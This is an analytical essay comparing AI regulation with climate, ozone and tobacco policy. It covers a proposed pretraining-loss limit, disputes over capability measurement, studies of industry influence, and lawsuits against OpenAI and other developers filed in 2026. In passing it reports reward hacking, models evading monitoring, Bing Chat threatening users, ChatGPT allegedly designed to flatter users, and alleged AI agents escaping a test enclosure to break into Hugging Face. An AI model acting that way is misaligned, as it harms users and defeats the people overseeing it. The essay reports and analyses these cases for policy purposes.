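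Climate policy also has a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, into which scientists convert the other greenhouse gases. By the IPCC's latest estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted warms the world by about 0.45°C. Officials can therefore work out how much warming a new coal plant would add, and two governments can trade cuts without arguing about how to measure them.

Finally, climate scientists made forecasts that others could check. Hausfather and colleagues, in Geophysical Research Letters in 2020, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after a correction for actual emissions.

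Governments signed the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol without a precise estimate of warming. From 1979 until 2013, the usual estimate was that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. But governments did have a range, and they knew which quantity to reduce.

The AI field has had trouble keeping any measurement going for long. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test published in 2020. The best model that year scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so nobody can honestly score much above 93%. Temperature has no such ceiling, so climate scientists don't have to replace their measure every few years.

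One way around this is to combine many tests, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index, which puts old and new models on a single scale. That makes a long series possible, but a point on the index doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of danger, or even usefulness, so the index is better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are.

### A thermometer for AI

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to set shared safety standards. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards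 are good enough.

To calculate perplexity, suppose a model gave the next four fragments of a test text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10% before seeing them. Their product is 0.01, and the fourth root of that is 0.316, a kind of average probability. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, about 3.2, which means the model was as unsure as someone choosing among roughly three equally likely options. A better model might give the same fragments 50%, 50%, 80% and 20%, for a perplexity of 2.2.

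Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. In the example, the loss falls from 1.15 to 0.80. Developers measure it after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Perplexity fell only from 2.7 options for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76, but a model that predicts text can also compress it, and the later model would compress the same code into 23% less space than GPT-3.5 would.

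Loss has an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits, because better algorithms don't undermine it. A limit set at a loss of 0.70 still applies to a developer who reaches it with half the chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the 4 December reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) also calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

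Kaplan nevertheless doubts that loss would work as a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which set OpenAI's models against Anthropic's own capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
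| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post otherwise friendly to the proposal, contains the most awkward case for it. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later, so an official who tracked only loss would have concluded that almost nothing happened in AI between 2023 and late 2025.

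Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains or how it formats the test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, describes an extreme case. A model that never produced the letter Z could be as capable as you like, but it would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero. A single zero in the multiplication makes the perplexity infinite. Under a limit, developers would want their loss to look high, so this is cheating in the profitable direction. (The common unit for climate has had its own cheats. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some chemical plants made more of a refrigerant than anyone needed, because they earned carbon credits for destroying a by-product.)

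Kaplan's last objection is that developers who had to stop improving pretraining would shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). A model that learns from rewards can learn to get the reward without doing the task. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from the same reply, that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train and would then move faster once the limit rose.

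Ivanov has the only estimate so far of how much a limit would achieve if developers obeyed it and shifted their effort elsewhere, based on 19 open-weight models released over 18 months. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A limit would therefore remove at most about half of the progress, with a plausible range of a quarter to two thirds. Ivanov is not sure that this holds for the leading companies, and under a real limit they would try harder at everything else. Halving the speed of progress would still be a large change, but much less than most people would understand by "a limit on how smarter than people AI can get".

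Pachocki acknowledged most of this in advance. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list his four caveats, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the fact that nobody knows how low the loss can go. They think a limit would be good but other proposals would be better, and that perplexity could be one part of a larger scheme. Kaplan likewise proposes using several measures instead, covering a model's general ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

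AI lacks the link from quantity to harm that the IPCC had. Researchers can predict a model's loss quite well from the amount of compute and data, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast of "transformative capabilities" for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is a start, but the phrase could mean almost anything, so it will be hard to tell afterwards whether the forecast was right.

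Even the existing record is in dispute. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) sets out the calculation, which covers 13 models. The change could be due to AI speeding up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, instead attributes it to OpenAI failing to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applying two years of ordinary research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Other indices of capability show no such break, which METR thinks may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*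 (2026).

Climate scientists once had a similar dispute. In the 1990s satellite data showed much less warming than thermometers on the ground, and sceptics often cited the gap. By 2005 researchers had traced most of it to drift in the satellites' orbits. They could settle the dispute because both instruments measured temperature and outsiders could access the data. Each AI company measures its loss on its own private code, so only the slopes of different companies' curves can be compared, and outsiders can't check the curves.

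OpenAI's essay doesn't say who would check compliance with the limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that it also doesn't set the first limit or any penalty for crossing it. Meanwhile, companies can delay their work by a set amount of time, which doesn't require an agreed measure of intelligence. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on the same day that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

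### Chimneys, spray cans and data centres

Carbon dioxide comes from billions of engines, boilers and fields, and a tonne has the same effect on the climate whichever of them it came from. Every country therefore gains from everyone else's cuts but pays for its own, which makes climate negotiations hard. For the same reason, an agreement can still work when some countries break it. If nine tenths of the world keeps its promises, it gets roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

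Some harms from AI, such as spam, fraud and lost jobs, add up as emissions do, but most of the catastrophes that campaigners fear would take only one dangerous model. Suppose five developers could build such a model and each is 90% likely to keep an agreement not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An AI agreement therefore needs far fewer members than a climate treaty, but each member must comply much more reliably.

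In the number of parties involved, AI is more like ozone depletion than climate change. CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A small number of chemical companies made them, and DuPont alone had about a quarter of the market. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production by the end of the century, and they later agreed to end it altogether. Every country has joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the planet by about 2040.

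People often cite the Montreal Protocol as proof that the world can act before a danger is certain, and it is a fair example. The treaty came months before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. But few users had to give anything up. A new refrigerator bought in 1996 kept food as cold as the old ones had. DuPont had told the American government that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation made them worth selling, and it stood to profit from the change.

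AI shares features with the problems both treaties addressed. Like CFC production, frontier training happens at a few sites that depend on a few suppliers, in this case chip makers. But AI itself is more like fossil fuel, because most of the economy wants more of it and it has no substitute. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, the most detailed case for the climate comparison, concedes that safe AI is unlikely ever to beat unsafe AI on price, the way solar power has beaten coal. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to make something like a substitute, an AI that answers scientific questions without pursuing goals of its own. If it works, the Montreal Protocol becomes a much better precedent, though LawZero's AI would not fully replace the agents that many customers are paying for.

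Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than violations of a climate or ozone agreement. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than it should. They traced much of the excess to eastern China without needing access to any factory, and the Chinese authorities cracked down. A secret training run would release no gas that outsiders could trace in this way.

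The part of the ozone treaty that does transfer to AI is its procedure for revising its rules. Expert panels report regularly to the members, who can then tighten the schedule for a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty. They needed this because some companies switched to other gases that damaged the ozone layer less, and then to HFCs, which leave ozone alone but warm the climate. A 2016 amendment added HFCs, and the list has grown from eight chemicals to nearly a hundred. Kaplan expects developers to respond to a limit on pretraining in a similar way, by shifting to reinforcement learning. Following the Montreal approach would mean starting with an imperfect limit and extending it to reinforcement learning when they do. This depends on members meeting often and experts seeing the companies' figures, neither of which requires a model to be physically similar to a gas.

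### Thirty years of conferences

The climate record is less encouraging. Countries held their first conference under the climate convention in 1995, but they first agreed on a text calling for a move away from fossil fuels in general at the 28th, in 2023. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and it left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

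Second Thoughts draws a hopeful lesson from this history, that campaigners should build organisations, relationships and public support years before they need them. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did when the essay came out, and few people could have imagined today's policies. The essay's best American example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, whose well-drafted climate measures came from organisations that had spent years preparing. Congress repealed many of those measures in 2025, but solar panels are still cheap, which suggests that the technology was a more durable achievement than the politics.

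AI might develop too quickly for a long game. The essay itself lists speed among the differences between AI and climate change, and argues that regulation will have to slow AI down if safety work can't keep up. The two leading companies were saying much the same by the end of 2026. The case for patience also assumes that the worst dangers are some way off, which was easier to believe in the months after ChatGPT's release.

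In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren suggests that both problems now lack political will more than technical solutions, and quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. That may be right, but the comparison makes the solutions for AI look better tested than they are. Engineers know that a wind farm replaces a coal plant because they have done it thousands of times, whereas nobody has tried the 40 measures on a superintelligence. OpenAI wants limits until monitoring improves, which implies that it doesn't think monitoring is good enough yet.

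Partisan division badly damaged American climate policy, but it was not there from the start. George H. W. Bush campaigned in 1988 on fighting the greenhouse effect. In 1997, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and two fifths of Republicans said so. In between, the issue had become associated with the Kyoto Protocol and Al Gore, a Democratic vice-president, and companies that stood to lose from climate policy had funded efforts to cast doubt on the science. The split developed even though the evidence improved and scientists became more certain over the same years.

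Politically, AI is still closer to where climate was in 1997. Dahlgren notes that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, up from 37% in 2021, and the Pew Research Center found almost no difference between the parties. Kyoto suggests that a partisan gap could open quickly once people associate the issue with a particular treaty or politician. That is a reason to have advocates whom both parties trust, and perhaps to be wary of comparing AI to climate in front of conservative audiences, who may take the comparison to mean that AI safety is the other side's cause.

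The charge of alarmism is harder to avoid, because some warnings about AI are alarming. Second Thoughts criticises a 2023 article in Time in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. The essay accepts the logic, since extinction would be worse than a nuclear war, but complains that Yudkowsky skipped most of the steps that would lead an ordinary reader to that conclusion. Climate scientists learned how much damage a single exaggeration can do. In 2007 the IPCC included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which had come from a campaign group's report and was badly wrong. The panel withdrew it in 2010, but opponents were still quoting it years later. The IPCC survived because temperature measurements continued to support its other findings. An AI panel that made the same kind of mistake would have less evidence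 to support the rest of its claims.

Campaigners sometimes hope that a panel's authority will move voters. Climate communicators have tested this by telling people that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The largest test, which Većkalov and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2024, included 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message corrected participants' estimates of the scientific consensus by about 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised their belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase their support for public action.

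AI safety advocates can't cite an expert consensus like the 97% figure used in climate advocacy. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more. These estimates give governments good reason to worry, but a slogan summarizing them would convey that experts disagree.

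The IPCC's main readers were always governments, though, and an AI panel could help them with a smaller, more routine job. It could write one test text, keep it secret, and have each developer's models predict it in front of an outside assessor. Models split up words differently, which would complicate the comparison, but Ivanov has already corrected for this in open-weight models. The first results might not prove much, just as Keeling's first season of carbon dioxide measurements on Mauna Loa didn't, but within a few years AI would have a shared series of measurements that didn't depend on companies grading their own models.

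## Are AI companies the new tobacco companies?

For decades, cigarette companies were the main judges of their own product. They knew more about tar and nicotine than any government did and told the public much less than they knew. Critics who compare AI companies to them suspect that AI companies also know more about the harm they do than they admit, and will carry on until courts and regulators stop them.

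### How tobacco control won

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely to have smoked than other patients. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco executives had already met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings on smoking directly, as Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. A month later they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising money for research and calling people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". An executive described the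 real strategy in a 1969 memo, writing that "doubt is our product".

From 1966, American cigarette packs had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues report that tobacco companies lobbied for this warning and resisted anything stronger, such as a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packs. The federal law also stopped states from requiring warnings of their own. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a later version of the law blocked many claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers, so the weak label they had lobbied for helped protect them in court.

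Between 1954 and 1994, smokers suing on their own brought more than 800 claims against tobacco companies. They won only two at trial, and appeal courts reversed both. The companies outspent them and told juries that nobody had forced the smokers to smoke.

Two events in 1994 changed this. First, thousands of pages of documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, copied by a paralegal, reached Congress and the newspapers. In a 1963 memo, the company's chief lawyer had called nicotine "an addictive drug". Weeks before the leak, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Second, Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers who were too poor to pay. The companies could not use the defense that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, because the plaintiff was the state. Florida changed its law to let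 the state prove its losses with statistics about all its patients instead of examining them one by one.

Nearly every state followed. Four settled separately, and in November 1998 the others signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies, which agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. The companies also gave up billboards and cartoon characters, closed their joint research and lobbying groups, and published their internal documents. An archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 14 million of those documents.

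The settlement probably reduced smoking mostly by raising prices, since the companies added about 45 cents to a pack within days. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to 24% in 1998 and 11% in recent years, and taxes and bans on indoor smoking also contributed to the decline. The payments to the states shrink when people buy fewer cigarettes, which gives them a financial interest in smoking, and the states have spent little of the money on prevention.

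The last part of the remedy is a treaty, the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Governments adopted it in 2003, and more than 180 countries have joined, though the United States signed but never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Under the article's guidelines, officials should meet the companies only when they have to, do so openly, and refuse their money and partnerships.

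### Counting influence

The most systematic evidence that AI companies behave like tobacco companies comes from Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. Regulatory capture happens when public bodies come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms that contribute to it, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and "playing victim". Two of them then read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they saw. They recorded 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

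The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reported that AI companies use techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The study can't quite show this, because the researchers based their list of techniques partly on earlier work about those industries and so were looking for the same techniques from the start. They also didn't analyze news about banks or supermarkets in the same way, where they would surely have found lobbying and complaints about red tape too.

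The choice of articles also made a large difference. The researchers took 25 from a collection they had shared among themselves and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but 3% of the Reuters articles. The "revolving door" between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The Reuters articles are the fairer sample, though their figures may be too low, since a news agency can't report lobbying it doesn't know about.

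What counts as capture is also partly a matter of judgement. Before comparing notes, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35. One reader labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, and the team dropped the label after discussing it. Settling disagreements this way is normal, but another team might have reached quite different numbers.

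Birhane and colleagues describe what companies do in public, but say their results do not show whether any of this conduct changed a law. Apart from the arguments about innovation, the most frequent kind of conduct was breaking existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour, or stretching their meaning. That is a reason to enforce those laws, whether or not AI companies resemble cigarette companies.

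*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which questions officials discuss at all, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. They mostly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. These are opinions, but the experts are in a position to see things that Reuters can't.

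*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of the AI faculty and 97% of those working on AI ethics had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. A single grant many years ago would count, so the figures are weak evidence of bias in any given paper, but they do show how hard it would be to find reviewers with no ties. Universities could turn tobacco money away because governments and charities also paid for cancer research, but researchers who study frontier models need access to them, which only the companies can give.

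### "More research is needed"

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, suspect that some opponents of AI regulation are repeating the tobacco industry's old request for more evidence. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart and ask readers to guess who said what. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

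The exercise is clever but proves less than it seems to. By 1965 the Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that existed. The members of Congress were writing about mass casualties, which no AI model had caused. A request for more evidence can be a delaying tactic in one case and reasonable in the other, and the wording doesn't show which.

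Casper and colleagues make a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they work and what they must record. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive limits, but it makes process rules more urgent because they produce the evidence. The paper lists 15 process rules, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Microsoft's Bing Chat illustrates the need for such rules. In 2023 the chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause.

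The paper also objects that five of the 17 signatories of a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy had business interests that the call did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. Three of the five, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Ion Stoica, later led, advised or reviewed the work on California's report, which nevertheless favoured making companies disclose more. A business interest is a reason to check someone's conclusion more carefully, but it is not enough reason to reject it.

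In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill that the members of Congress had opposed, then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, uses tobacco as one of its three main historical cases, along with the early internet and the energy industry. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the tobacco industry's secrecy hurt everyone, including the cigarette companies, which eventually paid enormous sums and lost their reputations. They recommend published safety information, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. They add that they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies, many of which they accuse of deliberate deception.

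That disclaimer makes the comparison more useful, since the recommendations work whether a company is dishonest, careless or just busy. Legislators rewrote a pending bill to follow the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employee whistleblowers.

The 1966 cigarette label is a precedent for what may happen to laws like this one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and many in the industry want a single national standard instead. Companies can fairly argue that fifty sets of rules are costly to follow. But a national standard can either let states set stricter rules or forbid them to, and it can either allow lawsuits or block them. The cigarette standard forbade stricter state rules and blocked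 lawsuits.

### Companies that advertise the danger

The obvious objection to the tobacco comparison is that AI companies do not deny their product is dangerous. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, calls their strategy the reverse of the tobacco industry's. Cigarette makers played down a present harm by calling for more research, while AI executives talk at length about a future one. Even the nuclear power industry, which risks real catastrophes, has always played them down.

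Kayser-Bril thinks that these warnings serve the companies. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed the call for a pause in training, but none of them paused. European politicians were then writing the AI Act to address documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Talk of extinction made these problems look small and suggested that only the developers could handle what they had built. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act. In a similar reading, which she calls cynical, Hiscott suggests that regulators may let the companies supervise themselves if they come to believe that only the companies understand the problem.

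Survey experiments have not supported the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (Hoes and Gilardi, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025), reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Officials might react differently from the public, but Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring arguments used to justify regulatory capture in the articles they studied, and catastrophic risk was not among them. In public, at least, the industry usually argues that regulation slows innovation and creates red tape. Warning of catastrophe would also be an odd way to avoid regulation, since such warnings inspired the Californian bill, which OpenAI opposed.

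The charge about self-supervision is stronger. Governments have mostly responded to the warnings by accepting the companies' own safety frameworks, which the companies can rewrite when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did. The Frank Statement of 1954 is a closer parallel here than Kayser-Bril allows, because the cigarette makers also presented themselves as responsible people who would look into the problem. An AI company that admits a danger and promises to manage it asks for the same trust. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend a fifth of the computing power it had then secured on controlling superintelligence, and the states now suing the company call its pledge on safety research unfulfilled.

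Dario Amodei made the comparison himself in a November 2025 interview with 60 Minutes. He explained that Anthropic talks about the dangers of AI because it could otherwise end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew about dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them. By that comparison, a company should both disclose dangers and prevent them, and speaking openly meets only the first standard. A cigarette company that had printed a skull and crossbones on every packet in 1954 would have been far more honest than the real ones, but its cigarettes would still have caused cancer.

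### What a plaintiff has to prove

Product liability law makes a company pay when a defect in its product injures someone. In American law, the defect can be a manufacturing fault (such as a cracked bottle), an unsafe design or a missing warning. The injured person must show that the defect existed and caused the injury. For a design defect, many courts also ask whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. Axios summarises the main questions for AI companies as "foreseeable" and "knew". A company is responsible for dangers it could have foreseen, and may owe extra, punitive damages if it knew about the danger and sold the product anyway.

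Plaintiffs suing AI companies must first overcome two defences that cigarette companies never had. The first is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, whose answers come from the company's own software. The second defence is freedom of speech. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

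Proving causation is harder, and tobacco lawsuits show why. If a product multiplies the risk of a disease by R, then roughly (R − 1)/R of the cases among its users would not have happened without it. Heavy smokers get lung cancer about 20 times as often as people who never smoked, so smoking causes about 19/20, or 95%, of their cases. A civil court must find that the product more likely than not caused the plaintiff's disease, so if statistics are the only evidence, R must be above 2.

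Suppose researchers found that heavy use of chatbots raised the risk of some serious mental illness by 30%. The relative risk would be 1.3, and chatbots would be responsible for about 23% of the cases among heavy users. No family could win a lawsuit on that number alone, because the illness would probably have happened anyway. But a state that paid for heavy users' treatment could seek 23% of the cost, much as Florida's 1994 law allowed the state to do for smokers.

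Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much chatbots raise or lower their users' risk of harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That shows how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not whether it helped or harmed them, since many were surely in distress before they opened it.

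Individual cases against AI companies have one advantage over tobacco cases, which is that a jury can read what the product told a particular person. Cigarettes leave no such record of how they harmed a particular smoker. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI cited the same logs in its defense, saying ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

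### The lawsuits of 2026

State attorneys general sued social media companies before they turned to AI companies. Stan puts the verdicts against social media companies at $375 million by June 2026 and quotes Senator Ed Markey as saying in March that the industry's "Big Tobacco moment" had arrived. In August Meta settled with the states over claims about teenagers. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) suggest that this settlement made the attorneys general more willing to sue technology companies, and they find many of the same accusations in the complaints against OpenAI.

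On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In an 83-page complaint, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and he wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The case moved to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Uthmeier expanded the suit from harm to users to the regulation of frontier development. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes his request to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

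On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI falsely claimed, especially to parents, that its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the alleged harms include encouraging violence, suicide and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate emotion so that they depend on it, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Texas has sued too, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

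On 12 November four campaign groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the aim as blocking the development of the companies' models. The plaintiffs quote the executives' own forecasts of disaster. Four days later, California sued OpenAI, as reported in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, which it says lasted about two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI removed the safeguards from models it knew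 were dangerous, tested them in a flawed enclosure, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out.

| Suit | Main legal claim | What the plaintiffs want | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Dangerous product, deceived consumers | Penalties, limits on new models, no ChatGPT for minors | Back in state court; request for limits filed on 28 September |
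| Eight states, 14 October | False claims of safety, misuse of children's data | Action under each state's consumer and privacy laws | Filed in eight state courts |
| Four campaign groups, 12 November | Unfair business practices | A court order against the developers, no damages | Filed in San Francisco |
| California, 16 November | Unfair business practices, public nuisance | A court order, penalties and removal of the danger | Filed in San Francisco |

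These cases are all recent, and most of the complaints contain allegations that no court has tested. The states accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe, while the campaign groups accuse five companies of warning the public that AI might kill everyone and building it anyway. Both accusations can be true, because a company can reassure parents about today's chatbot while warning about future systems. But a deception claim is weak when the company has disclosed the risk, so the states' approach would not cover the catastrophic risks that the companies openly describe.

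The campaign groups' approach would cover those risks but faces other obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter a practice, which may allow these groups to sue. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt the work of five of the world's largest companies, and most judges would probably prefer to leave that decision to legislators.

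California's claim of public nuisance, meaning an interference with the rights of the whole community, is more plausible. States made the same claim against tobacco companies and later opioid makers, with mixed results. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta can reply that breaking into another company's computers isn't the sale of a product.

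### Documents and conflicts of interest

The tactic of forcing companies to hand over documents transfers very well to AI. It worked against tobacco companies because they studied their product, wrote down what they found and had a financial reason to keep quiet, and because courts could order them to produce the documents. AI companies meet all these conditions. Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents, has already made public Altman's 2015 message to Musk about a "Manhattan Project for AI". Discovery begins once a suit survives the early attempts to dismiss it, so even a plaintiff who eventually loses may get useful documents.

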